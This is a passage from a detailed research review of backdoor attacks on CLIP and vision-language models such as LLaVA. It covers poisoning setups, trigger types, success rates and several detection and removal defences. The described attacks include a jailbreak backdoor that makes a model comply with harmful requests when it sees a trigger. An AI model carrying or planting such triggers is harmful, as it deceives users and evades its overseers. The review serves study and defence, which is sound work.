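He and colleagues divided a backdoor's effect among components. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, asked whether the change in the weights that produces a backdoor can be separated from everything else the model has learned. They fine-tune the backdoored model, with weights $\theta_b$, a little further on triggered examples only. The resulting change is their estimate of the backdoor's direction in weight space, the trigger vector. They then take a step the opposite way:

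$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t ,$$

where $\theta_{b+t}$ are the weights after the extra fine-tuning and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In other words, they make the backdoor slightly stronger, note how the weights moved, and reverse the movement.

They first backdoored the image encoder of a small CLIP model on three sets of photographs, with 3% of the images poisoned. The triggers were a square patch, faint noise over the whole image, and a slight warp. Subtraction brought the attack success rate from above 91% to below 2% in all nine cases, and the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average.

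They also used half a million captioned images to backdoor complete CLIP models of two sizes, the same small one and the larger ViT-L/14. The table gives the attack success rate for ViT-L/14. CleanCLIP is a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, whereas the trigger vector needed 1,500 triggered ones.

| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | Trigger vector, trigger known | Trigger vector, trigger reconstructed |
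|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 15.3% |
| Noise (Blended) | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 100.0% | 73.6% | 0.1% | not possible |

With the trigger known, accuracy on clean images fell by about two points for BadCLIP and by less than one for the others. CleanCLIP lowered it by four to six points. The last column uses DECREE, which reconstructs a trigger by searching for a small pattern that gives all images similar vectors. DECREE fails to detect BadCLIP. In the other cases, the real trigger kept weakening after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so Abdelraheem and colleagues continued increasing $\alpha$ for a while. The two triggers apparently rely on overlapping but not identical changes in the weights.

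To test for separation more directly, Abdelraheem and colleagues split the model's total change since before the attack into the trigger vector and a remainder, which they treat as the clean part. If the parts are separate, the clean part alone should give clean images the same labels as both parts together, and the trigger vector alone should do the same for triggered images. They found little disagreement over a wide range of strengths. The comparison on clean images adds little because it largely repeats the finding that subtracting the trigger vector preserves clean accuracy. The comparison on triggered images is more informative because it tests whether adding the trigger vector to the original CLIP is enough to install the backdoor.

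A vector from a model fine-tuned on ImageNet also removed the same kind of backdoor from a model fine-tuned on SUN397, a set of photographs of scenes, even though the attacker's target label was different. The patch trigger's success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, so the vector can't consist mainly of the link to one particular label. The transfer worked less well for the noise trigger. Its success rate fell to 5.1%, but the model lost about 16% of its accuracy.

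Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on triggered examples, also brought the attack success rate in ViT-L/14 to almost zero when the trigger was known. But it was much harder to control, and training for slightly too long sharply reduced clean accuracy. The trigger vector covers all the encoder's weights, so it can't be used on its own to identify which components matter. One could connect it to the findings of He and colleagues by measuring how much of a patch trigger's vector lies in the last layer's attention heads and how much of a noise trigger's vector lies in the late MLPs.

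### Triggers in the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder can also hold a backdoor. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), which studies what happens when developers reuse backdoored CLIP models, describes attacks that enter through poisoned captions instead of image patches. If such a backdoor were entirely in the text encoder, splitting the image vector into contributions from the image encoder's components would show nothing unusual.

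Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, studied text encoders that turn any prompt containing a trigger, such as "zzzz", into the vector of the attacker's target. They compared the final vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ of all the tokens in a prompt, using the average similarity

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j).$$

Prompts with the trigger consistently scored higher than clean ones, typically around 0.8. The tokens' vectors had become so similar that the rest of the prompt hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues call this effect feature assimilation.

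They trace it to attention. In a clean encoder, most of the attention goes to the token that marks the beginning of the text. In the backdoored encoder, most of the attention in "zzzz a man with glasses" goes to "zzzz" instead. Each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors supplied by the tokens it attends to, so tokens that attend mostly to the same token end up with similar vectors. Suppose two tokens each take a share $w$ from the trigger and the rest from unrelated vectors of the same length. Their new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 when $w = 0.5$ and 0.99 when $w = 0.9$. Clean prompts also concentrate attention on one token, but their token vectors don't become this similar. The proof by Wang and colleagues explains this by assuming that the beginning token supplies a small vector compared with those of the other tokens.

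The shift in attention and the growing similarity appeared at almost the same time during training. This is a correlation, but an attempt to evade detection gives some support to a link between them. When Wang and colleagues penalised similarity between tokens while planting the backdoor, the attack still worked at least 97.5% of the time and their detector still caught about 97% of the models. Lyu reports a comparable concentration of attention on the trigger in BERT, though in fewer heads. In the 1% of heads that focus most on the trigger, it received an average attention weight of 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones.

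The detector can be used without knowing the trigger. It inserts an adjustable vector after the beginning token and optimises it until the tokens become similar and the output moves away from both its original value and the output of a trusted reference model. The vector doesn't have to match any word, so there is no need to search through all possible strings.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

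Wang and colleagues also ran this search successfully on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder. With the optimised vector in the prompt, an image generator using the encoder produced nearly the same picture whatever the other words were. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a network err on almost any input. Unlike an ordinary text trigger, it is a vector rather than a word, so no user could type it.

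To separate such features from planted ones, the detector measures how the search's loss changes when the optimised vector moves slightly. The loss usually forms a smooth bowl around a planted feature but is irregular around a natural one. The detector therefore requires at least 80% of its curvature measurements to be positive, as they are at the bottom of a bowl. In one test, lowering this threshold to 60% reduced the share of alarms that were correct from 76% to 63%. Across 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models of three designs, the full method found 89% of the backdoors. Judging from the reported figures, it also flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP models, so the two kinds of feature cannot always be distinguished this way.

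Huang and colleagues found an accidental backdoor that is closer to a planted one. In CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images, they found 798 images associated with a birthday cake. That is about 0.03% of the collection, roughly three times the share that Carlini and Terzis needed for their attack. Triggers that Huang and colleagues reconstructed from trained models had success rates of 92.4% and 98.9%. The backdoor was present in a publicly released model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, which had trained it on the larger CC12M collection. That collection presumably contains similar images.

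In the birthday cake case, training tied a recurring visual pattern to a caption, just as it does in an attack or when CLIP learns what a cake is, and the weights hold no record of anyone's intentions. This doesn't fit well with much of the research, which treats a backdoor as something an attacker adds to a network and a defender can find and remove. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) likewise describes a backdoor as a movement between concepts the model has already learned, and builds an attack by manipulating such concepts.

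A backdoor can be separable from the rest of a model without being a foreign object, because researchers can also add ordinary skills to a model or subtract them. Abdelraheem and colleagues borrowed their method from that work and used it to subtract a trigger vector with little damage to the rest of the model. Removing heads can also correct ordinary mistakes. Gandelsman and colleagues used a set of bird photographs in which the background, land or water, misleads the model about the species, much like a weak trigger that nobody planted. Removing the heads associated with the background raised accuracy on the hardest group of photographs from 48% to 73%.

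Methods that compare a model with a reference model assumed to be clean will miss an accidental backdoor if both models learned it from the same web data. This problem affects the detector that Wang and colleagues built, which uses a reference model, and the model diffing that Mahmoud and colleagues applied to language models.

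## The projector of LLaVA as the place where a backdoor is stored

An attacker can backdoor a vision-language model by poisoning only the projector, the small network between CLIP's encoder and the language model. In LLaVA-1.5 the projector has about 21 million weights (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*), about 0.3% as many as the seven-billion-weight language model. LLaVA's developers publish projectors as separate files, so a user could combine a backdoored projector with a clean encoder and a clean language model.

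*ProjLens*, published in April 2026, tries to explain how such a backdoor works. It fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B on data with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, training only the projector and keeping the encoder and language model frozen. Every difference from the original model therefore has to start in the projector, which makes the backdoor easier to study but also fixes its location in advance. The experiment shows that a projector can hold a backdoor, but it doesn't show that a backdoor would end up there if training could also change the language model, as LLaVA's usual fine-tuning does.

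The researchers planted four backdoors, each in its own copy of the model:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Random noise over the whole image | Refuses to answer a question about the image |
| Injected sentence | Green patch of 14 by 14 pixels in a fixed place | Normal caption, then "Bad model with backdoor injection" |
| False caption | Red prohibition sign in a random place | "A pink elephant flying in the sky" |
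| Jailbreak | Oil-painting style | Complies with a harmful request |

The ASR was between 82% and 98%.

The refusal backdoor also affected clean images. *ProjLens* measures how likely the model is to write the attacker's sentence $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ by taking a per-token average of the probabilities,

$$P = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid \text{image},\ \text{question},\ y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\Big)^{1/n}.$$

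On clean images, this figure rose from 13.3% before fine-tuning to 50.9% after. The model still answered normally because it always wrote the most likely next token, and a refusal was rarely the most likely way to start.

The rise overstates how close the model comes to refusing a clean image. The refusal has about 25 tokens, and a per-token average of 50.9% gives the whole sentence a probability of about one in 20 million. The average also mixes the probability of starting the refusal with the probability of finishing it. A model that gave the first token a probability of one in 10,000 and then completed the sentence with certainty would average 69%. Much of the increase could therefore come from the model learning how the sentence continues. The probability of the first token alone would be a better measure.

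### Reading the trigger from the projector's output

The researchers first checked whether they could detect the trigger in the projector's output. They averaged the vectors of all the image tokens and trained a probe, a small three-layer network, to separate triggered images from clean ones. Its $F_1$ score was 98% for the jailbreak, 86% for the refusal, 82% for the injected sentence and 71% for the false caption. The last score may be low because of the averaging, since LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens and a small sign changes only a few of them.

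*ProjLens* also describes two failed attempts. A 7-by-7-pixel green patch produced an ASR of only 1.5%, and noise confined to a 14-by-14-pixel square reached 7.65%. The probe did badly in both cases. Its $F_1$ for the small patch was 19%, the score a probe would get if it found 12% of the triggered images and half of its detections were correct. The researchers conclude that a backdoor can form only if the projector turns the trigger into a distinct feature.

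That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the projector's role. The failed triggers were also smaller or fainter than the successful ones, so the frozen encoder may have barely represented them, leaving the projector little to pass on. By contrast, CLIP's encoder very probably represents an oil-painting style even without backdoor training. The usual control is to run the same probe on the original projector's output, where it might detect the style just as well. Without that control, the result shows only that the trigger is decodable.

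### A diffuse change with a few important directions

The researchers next compared the projector's weights before and after the attack. For each of its two layers, they used singular value decomposition to split the change $\Delta W$ into ranked directions. The first few singular values $\sigma_i$ were not much larger than the rest, as they should be if the backdoor made up most of the change. The largest was about 2.1 for the jailbreak and below 1.7 for the other backdoors. The top direction accounted for just under half of the variation for the jailbreak and about 20% for the others.

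But removing a few of these directions often greatly weakened the backdoor. Let $\Delta W_k$ be the part of the change that lies in the top $k$ directions. The researchers subtracted it from one layer of the backdoored projector and tested the model on triggered images. In the table of results, accuracy is the share of correct answers about the image, the harmless rate is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't fulfil, and CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. A higher score is better in every row.

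| Backdoor and measure | Layer | Before removal | Top 1 removed | Top 2 removed | Top 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, accuracy | First | 6.0% | 20.8% | 70.5% | 61.8% |
| Refusal, accuracy | Second | 6.0% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.8% |
| Injected sentence, CIDEr | First | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Injected sentence, CIDEr | Second | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| False caption, CIDEr | First | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
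| False caption, CIDEr | Second | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Jailbreak, harmless rate | First | 28.9% | 86.9% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| Jailbreak, harmless rate | Second | 29.9% | 37.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

(The two starting values for the jailbreak describe the same model, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

For the refusal backdoor, editing one direction in the second layer or two in the first restored most of the lost accuracy. The false caption depended mainly on the second layer and the jailbreak mainly on the first. The best place to edit therefore varies between backdoors, even in a network this small.

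The two findings are compatible because $\sigma_i$ measures how far the weights moved in a direction, not how much that movement matters for a particular behaviour. The clean examples in the training data presumably account for much of the diffuse remainder. A backdoor also doesn't always lie in the top direction. In *Watch the Weights*, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts in one poisoned language model ranked twelfth in its matrix.

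The backdoor that injects a sentence is the exception, since removing directions from the first layer raised its CIDEr score only slightly, and removing them from the second lowered it. *ProjLens* treats the low-rank structure as a general property of these backdoors. This result doesn't support that claim, but CIDEr is too poor a measure here to refute it. The backdoored model writes a normal caption before adding the attacker's sentence, so the score was never very low, and a change from 0.37 to 0.42 doesn't show whether the sentence disappeared. Counting how often the sentence still appears would resolve this.

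A broader weakness is the lack of a comparison with other directions. Removing every direction would restore the layer's original weights, so some recovery is expected as $k$ grows. But recovery is strikingly large at $k = 1$ or 2, and removing one or two random directions of similar size would show whether the choice of directions matters. Two studies of other models suggest that it does. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, removing the chosen directions always worked, while removing random ones gave erratic results. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, reduced a text model's ASR from 60.4% to zero by removing one direction from each matrix that the attacker had fine-tuned. When they removed random directions instead, the ASR was 72.9%.

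Fu and Gao also retrained the repaired model on just five poisoned examples, and the backdoor returned almost completely within one pass through the data. The loss on that first pass was less than a fifth of the loss for a model that had never had the backdoor, so the repaired weights still held something that made relearning easier. Low-rank removal can therefore show that a backdoor depends on a direction without showing that the direction contains all of it.

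*ProjLens* also tried the reverse experiment, adding $\Delta W_k$ to the original projector. For the refusal backdoor, adding the top direction produced an ASR of zero, while adding the top three in both layers produced 75.4%. Removing a single direction was therefore enough to break most of the refusal backdoor, but adding one was not enough to create it.

### The search for trigger neurons

The projector has a hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. *BadNets* had found neurons in an image classifier that were active only when the trigger was present, and *ProjLens* looked for such neurons in this layer. For each neuron, it computed the average activation and how often the activation was positive, once on clean images and once on triggered ones. The distributions of these values over all the neurons were almost identical for clean and triggered images.

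This makes a large group of trigger neurons unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a small group, because the distribution can stay the same even when individual neurons change. For example, three neurons could have averages of 1, 2 and 3 on clean images and 3, 1 and 2 on triggered ones. A handful of neurons would also be hard to see among 4,096, and Zeng and colleagues needed fewer than ten to plant a backdoor in a language model. Comparing each neuron's activity on clean and triggered inputs, as Gu and colleagues did, would be a more sensitive test. The published curves are for the refusal backdoor, whose noise covers the whole image, and a patch or a sign might be more likely to have its own detectors.

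Evidence from pruning is mixed. Wang and colleagues backdoored the connector (the general term for a component like LLaVA's projector) of PandaGPT, a model that takes images, sound and text. Pruning 30% of the connector's neurons left an ASR of at least 96%. Pruning 40% cut the ASR to between 4% and 25%, depending on the type of input, while a measure of caption quality fell only from 0.171 to 0.165. The additional 10% must have mattered far more to the backdoor than to captions. This makes it unlikely that the backdoor was spread evenly over the connector, although it doesn't show that those neurons respond only to triggers.

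### A shared drift towards the attacker's words

Since neither the weights nor the neurons gave a simple picture, the researchers turned to what the projector does to an image. Let $X$ hold the encoder's output for one image, with one row $x_j$ for each token. They ran it through the backdoored and the original projector, subtracted the results, and applied singular value decomposition to the difference:

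$$\Delta E = f_{\text{backdoored}}(X) - f_{\text{original}}(X) = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Numbering the directions from zero, as *ProjLens* does, one can read the largest term as follows. The vector $v_0$ is the direction in which the image tokens move, and the $j$-th entry of $u_0$ says how far token $j$ moves relative to the others, so that

$$\text{shift of token } j \approx \sigma_0\, u_0[j]\; v_0 .$$

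Unlike the weight changes, these differences had a dominant direction, with singular values above 800. A $\sigma_0$ of 800 over 576 tokens corresponds to a typical shift of about $800/\sqrt{576} \approx 33$ per token along $v_0$.

The direction $v_0$, which *ProjLens* calls a universal drift vector, was nearly the same for every image, with or without the trigger. Its average cosine similarity between clean and triggered images was 0.92 for the refusal backdoor and above 0.99 for the others. The pattern of shifts over the tokens, $u_0$, varied much more, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.45.

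To interpret the drift in terms of the language model's vocabulary, the researchers applied the logit lens to $v_0$. For the refusal backdoor, the top words were "given" and "nor" for 40% of the samples and "I" and "m" for 32%. The attacker's sentence starts with "I'm sorry" and contains the word "given". The projector thus seems to push every image towards the refusal, which would also explain the higher probability on clean images.

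But if clean images move in the same direction, why do only the triggered ones produce a refusal? The proposed answer is distance. Within an image, the entries of $u_0$ rose almost linearly with the norm (length) of the encoder's vector for each token, with a correlation above 0.95. Roughly, then,

$$\text{shift of token } j \approx c\,\lVert x_j\rVert\, v_0$$

for some constant $c$. According to what *ProjLens* calls the Trojan Projection Hypothesis, the trigger changes the norms of certain image tokens. This changes how far those tokens drift, and the language model responds to the difference.

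An invented example with two image tokens shows the idea. Suppose their norms are 10 and 40, $c$ is 0.1 and $v_0$ is $(0, 1)$. The tokens shift by 1 and 4:

$$\Delta E_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma_0 = \sqrt{17} \approx 4.1, \qquad u_0 \approx (0.24,\ 0.97).$$

Now a trigger on the first patch raises that token's norm to 30. It shifts by 3 instead of 1:

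$$\Delta E_{\text{triggered}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma_0 = 5, \qquad u_0 = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

The direction $v_0$ is the same in both cases, but the total shift rises from 5 to 7. If the language model refuses whenever the total exceeds 6, it answers the question about the clean image and refuses the one about the triggered image. No neuron has to detect the trigger, because the encoder's ordinary response to it changes the norm.

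This is a neat explanation, and it connects several of the findings. It is also much more specific than the evidence for it.

### What ordinary fine-tuning would look like

The difference $\Delta E$ compares the backdoored projector with the one LLaVA had before any of this training. In between, the projector learned from the poisoned examples and from ten times as many clean ones. Write $f_{\text{control}}$ for a projector fine-tuned on the clean examples alone. The difference then has two parts,

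$$\Delta E = \big[f_{\text{backdoored}}(X) - f_{\text{control}}(X)\big] + \big[f_{\text{control}}(X) - f_{\text{original}}(X)\big],$$

and only the first concerns the backdoor. *ProjLens* analyses the sum. The same applies to its weight changes.

Two of its three main observations could appear without any backdoor. In another invented case, the projector is a single matrix, and harmless fine-tuning adds 0.1 times the identity matrix to it. This change has no dominant direction, since all its singular values are 0.1. Two image tokens with most of their content in common, $(10, 1)$ and $(40, -2)$, then shift by $(1, 0.1)$ and $(4, -0.2)$. Both shifts point almost exactly along the first axis, and the size of each is proportional to its token's norm. So a harmless update can produce a diffuse change in the weights, a shared drift direction and a perfect relation to the norm, provided the encoder's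 vectors have a large component in common.

As in that example, tokens with larger norms should shift further after almost any fine-tuning, whatever its purpose. For large inputs, the projector's activation function behaves much like a ReLU. If the biases are also ignored, doubling an encoder vector doubles the output of any such projector, before or after fine-tuning, so the difference between the two outputs doubles too.

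In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) used the missing control in their work on CLIP. They fine-tuned one model on poisoned data and another on clean data for the same task, and defined the backdoor as the difference between their weights. One clean model isn't quite enough, because training runs also differ by chance. The weight changes of models they fine-tuned for the same task had cosine similarities of only about 0.55. They therefore also compared a backdoored model with several clean ones and kept only the weights whose differences all had the same sign. A similar comparison for LLaVA would need only a few more training runs of a small network.

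The words decoded from the drift are the best reason to link it to the backdoor, since learning to answer ordinary questions about images shouldn't push a projector towards "I'm". Even so, the drift could be a side effect of the poisoning instead of the way the trigger works. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as baking or risky investments, without any trigger. The difference in activations before and after fine-tuning revealed the subject even when the models processed unrelated text. Adding that difference to the activations made the models write text that resembled the training data. The study attributes this to overfitting, in which the model learns a constant push towards whatever the training examples have in common.

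In the *ProjLens* experiment, every poisoned example for the refusal backdoor had the same answer. Overfitting to that answer would produce a constant push towards "I'm sorry" on all images, and something else might then separate triggered images from clean ones. One point against this explanation is that mixing unrelated examples into the training data largely removed the effect in the language models, and about 91% of the examples in the LLaVA experiment were clean. Those clean examples were for the same task, though, so they may have diluted the effect less than unrelated examples would.

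The decoding needs some caution. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods describe image tokens inside language models. In nine models trained for the study, the logit lens gave a sensible description for fewer than a quarter of the tokens in early layers. Comparing the tokens with the language model's own activations on whole sentences worked much better, and image tokens entering the language model resembled text activations from its middle layers. The projector's output comes before the first layer, where the logit lens is least reliable. It is encouraging that two of the refusal's first tokens appeared anyway, but the decoding also produced "nor", which isn't in the refusal. Decoding the drift of a control projector would show which words appear regardless of the attack.

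The account also fits some of the four backdoors better than others. With the language model frozen, the projector can make it produce the attacker's words only through the vectors it places among the image tokens. A push towards "I'm" is a natural way to start a refusal. For the injected sentence, however, the model has to describe the image correctly before adding the attacker's words, and a push towards those words on every token doesn't explain the delay. *ProjLens* shows decoded words only for the refusal.

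### Can the norm act as the switch?

A correlation between norm and shift within each image doesn't show that the norm distinguishes triggered images from clean ones, and the similarities of $u_0$ provide little evidence that it does. If triggers produced their own pattern of shifts, triggered images should resemble one another more than they resemble clean ones. For the refusal backdoor, the average similarity was 0.33 between two clean images, 0.36 between two triggered ones and 0.35 between one of each. For the green patch, all three averages were 0.35, even though the patch was always in the same place.

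There are two ways around this. A patch that changes only one or two of 576 tokens may be too small to affect the average. Noise that makes every token drift further by the same factor would increase $\sigma_0$ but leave $u_0$ unchanged, because $u_0$ always has length 1. Comparing $\sigma_0$ for the same images with and without the trigger would therefore be more informative than examining the pattern over tokens.

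Large norms are also common without a trigger. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that most image tokens in the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, had a norm below 60, while three to five in a typical image exceeded 100. If the norm controls the drift, those few tokens drift furthest in every clean image, and some clean images with unusually many of them should set off the refusal by accident. In the two-token example, a clean image with norms of 30 and 40 would get the same refusal as the triggered one. Searching for such images would be an easy way to test the hypothesis.

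It is also unclear how much the language model relies on these tokens. Luo and colleagues found that it gave them about seven times as much attention as other image tokens, but *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that language models largely ignore the encoder's high-norm tokens. If the second finding holds for LLaVA, the largest shifts would be in the tokens with the least direct influence on the language model.

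A less obvious difficulty is that LLaVA's language model rescales every token's vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP block. If the original projector maps the first token in the example to 0.2 times its norm along the first axis, the backdoored projector's output is $(2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1)$ on the clean image and $(6, 0) + (0, 3) = (6, 3)$ with the trigger. These vectors point in the same direction, so they are identical after rescaling. If the norm multiplies a token's content and its drift equally, the first layer's rescaled input is the same with or without the trigger.

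The norm could still matter. Biases and the activation function make the proportion inexact, and later layers add their output to the unscaled vector, so a long vector changes direction less than a short one. But the drift probably has to grow relative to the rest of the token, and the correlation with the norm doesn't show that it does. A simpler way for the trigger to cause this growth would be to change the direction of the encoder's vectors, which the projector could then map further towards the refusal.

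Interventions could distinguish between these possibilities. One would rescale the encoder's vectors for a clean image to the norms they have with the trigger, keeping their directions, and test whether the model refuses. Another would restore the clean norms on a triggered image. A third would subtract each token's component along $v_0$, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for the backdoor direction in vision transformers. The removal experiment may already approximate this third intervention. The top direction of the second layer's weight change adds a multiple of a fixed vector to each image token, and removing that direction restored most of the accuracy lost to the refusal backdoor. If the fixed vector is close to $v_0$, this result would be causal evidence for the drift, but not for the role of the norm.

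### Evidence from other models

Nobody seems to have replicated *ProjLens*, and its results come from one model with one type of projector. Independent work does support its basic premise that a small connector can hold a backdoor while everything around it stays clean. Wang and colleagues poisoned only the connector in three other models, PandaGPT, NExT-GPT and ChatBridge. The ASR was at least 99.5% when the triggering input was of the same type as the poisoned data, such as an image for an image backdoor. In PandaGPT, none of the clean inputs tested produced the attacker's output. Wang and colleagues also mention TrojVLM, an earlier attack that trained only the adapter between the encoder and the language model.

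They describe a compact region in the connector's output space that leads to the attacker's sentence, rather than a shared drift. Clean inputs fall well outside this region. An attacker can also activate the backdoor with a type of data that was never poisoned, by calculating an input that lands there. However, inputs calculated directly against a clean PandaGPT connector already produced the sentence 81.5% of the time for images and more than 98% of the time for sound and text, so the high success rates don't by themselves show that the poisoned region is responsible. The two accounts could also describe the same mechanism at different scales, since a drift that is strong enough only on triggered images would move them into a separate region.

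*ProjLens* presents its mechanism as different from those in text-only models, where Yu and colleagues traced backdoors to a few dozen attention heads. Some of that contrast follows from the study's design, because the language model was frozen and its heads couldn't change. The heads still have to move the drift's effect from the image tokens to the position where the answer starts, but the experiments stop at the projector's output and don't trace this step.

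*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) suggests that the later layers deserve as much attention as the projector. It examined three multimodal models under six attacks, with triggers in the image, the text or both. In the backdoored models, the layers were abnormally inconsistent with each other, mainly at the tokens that held the trigger, and more so in deeper layers. Enforcing consistency in those layers lowered the average ASR from 98.6% to 1.1% without any information about the backdoor. A defender can therefore stop the attack inside the language model, well after the projector, even when the trigger is in the image.

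## Attention to image tokens in backdoored vision-language models

Several studies have examined how attention heads carry a trigger's effect from the image tokens to the answer, which *ProjLens* didn't trace. They measured how much attention the language model gives to image tokens that hold a trigger. Hiding the right tokens usually stops the backdoor, but the studies disagree about which layers are involved and even whether heads give the image more attention or less.

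### Keeping only the trigger's tokens

In the simplest experiment, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024, *TrojVLM*) backdoored BLIP-2, a VLM, by training only its Q-Former, the connector that condenses the encoder's image tokens into 32 vectors for the language model. When an image contained the trigger, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, the backdoored model still described the image but inserted a sentence boasting of the attack. The attack succeeded at least 97.9% of the time on three sets of captioned photographs.

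Lyu and colleagues then kept only the image tokens that contained the trigger, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to zero. The ASR stayed high. In one example, the model wrote the attacker's sentence followed by "a man wearing a white shirt and black pants". When they set every token to zero, it wrote only the description of the man. The model apparently produces that description when it gets no image information, and the trigger's tokens were enough to add the attacker's sentence.

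The experiment doesn't show that the backdoor needs those particular tokens, because CLIP-style encoders mix information between patches and other tokens may also carry traces of the trigger. Zeroing the 1% and keeping the rest would test this. The zeroing seems to happen before the Q-Former, so the experiment doesn't show what the language model does with the signal. Saliency maps suggest that the Q-Former still drew on the rest of the image when the trigger was present. One of its 32 vectors drew on a broad area that included the trigger, while three others concentrated on the plates that the user's question was about.

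### Attention that collapses onto a patch

Lyu's dissertation, which includes the BLIP-2 experiment, also reports that many heads in BERT shift their attention to a trigger word. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, looked for a similar shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. They fine-tuned both with LoRA on data in which 10% of the images had a small black square in the centre. On clean images, attention from the start of the answer was spread over the relevant parts of the picture. On triggered images, it concentrated on the square in some layers, an effect they call attention collapse.

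They average the attention over a layer's heads and use entropy to measure how widely it is spread across the image tokens. Entropy is low when a few tokens get most of the attention. Attention spread evenly over LLaVA's 576 image tokens has an entropy of 6.36. The black square touches about four tokens, and attention divided evenly among those four has an entropy of 1.39.

Their defence, BYE, computes this entropy for every training example and keeps the layers in which the values form two well-separated groups. It averages the entropy over those layers, discards the examples in the low-entropy group and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest. For LLaVA, it found 80–99% of the poisoned examples, depending on the dataset. The ASR fell from 83–100% to at most 1.4%, and clean performance changed by no more than about three points. The fall in ASR shows that entropy identifies poisoned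 examples, but not that the backdoor works through collapsed attention, because the second model was trained on hardly any poisoned data.

In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) intervened on the backdoored model itself, using the same two models and kind of trigger. Attention maps for clean and triggered images looked alike in the early layers. Attention began to concentrate on the trigger in the middle layers, and this concentration grew stronger towards the final layers. They suggest that the backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact because the early layers still extract visual features as before.

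PurMM removes suspicious tokens in three steps:

1. In every layer, average the attention that each image token receives from later positions. Sort the tokens into clusters by this average and flag the cluster with the highest values.
2. Keep every token flagged in the second half of the layers. Keep a token flagged only in the first half if it lies within one position of those on the image grid.
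3. Set the remaining flagged tokens to zero before they enter the language model, and generate the answer again.

On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, PurMM cut the attack success rate against LLaVA from 99.6% to 0.8%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.4% to 83.9%, close to the accuracy on clean images. PurMM doesn't check whether an image is suspicious, so it also removes tokens from clean images, which lowered LLaVA's clean performance by two to five points.

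As a control, Jiang and colleagues zeroed a random 20% of the image tokens, and the attack success rate barely changed. This is a weak comparison because, if the trigger covers four tokens, random removal eliminates all four in only about one image in 600. A fairer test of whether the choice of tokens matters would be to zero tokens that receive a lot of attention but lie away from the trigger.

### Attention taken from the question

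Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, compared attention to the image with attention to the user's question. In the middle layers of an ordinary VLM, image tokens get much less attention than text. Triggered images reversed this, an effect they call attention stealing. Their defence, CleanSight, computes a ratio for each head $h$ in layer $l$,

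$$S^{l,h} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j^{l,h}}{\sum_{j \in \text{question}} \alpha_j^{l,h}} ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention that token $j$ receives from the position generating the answer. A head that gives the image 10% of its attention and the question 40% has a ratio of 0.25. If a trigger swaps these shares, the ratio rises to 4.

CleanSight uses layers 10 to 12, because earlier research had found that LLaVA starts to combine image and text at around layer 10. It collects the ratios of all the heads there into a list $s$ and measures how unusual the list is,

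$$d(s) = \left\lVert \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations for 200 clean examples. It flags an input if $d$ exceeds the value that 99% of clean examples stay below. For flagged inputs, it finds the image tokens that receive more than a set amount of attention from any head in layer 12, and blocks all later layers from attending to them.

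The table gives a selection of results for both defences. The clean score is accuracy, or a similar score for visual questions.

| Defence | Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurMM | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Patch | 99.6% | 0.8% | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| PurMM | InternVL2.5-8B | Patch | 97.5% | 8.5% | 97.9 | 90.3 |
| PurMM | InternVL2.5-8B, diagrams | Patch | 93.1% | 31.5% | 97.2 | 93.9 |
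| CleanSight | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Patch (BadNet) | 100% | 0% | 62.9 | 62.6 |
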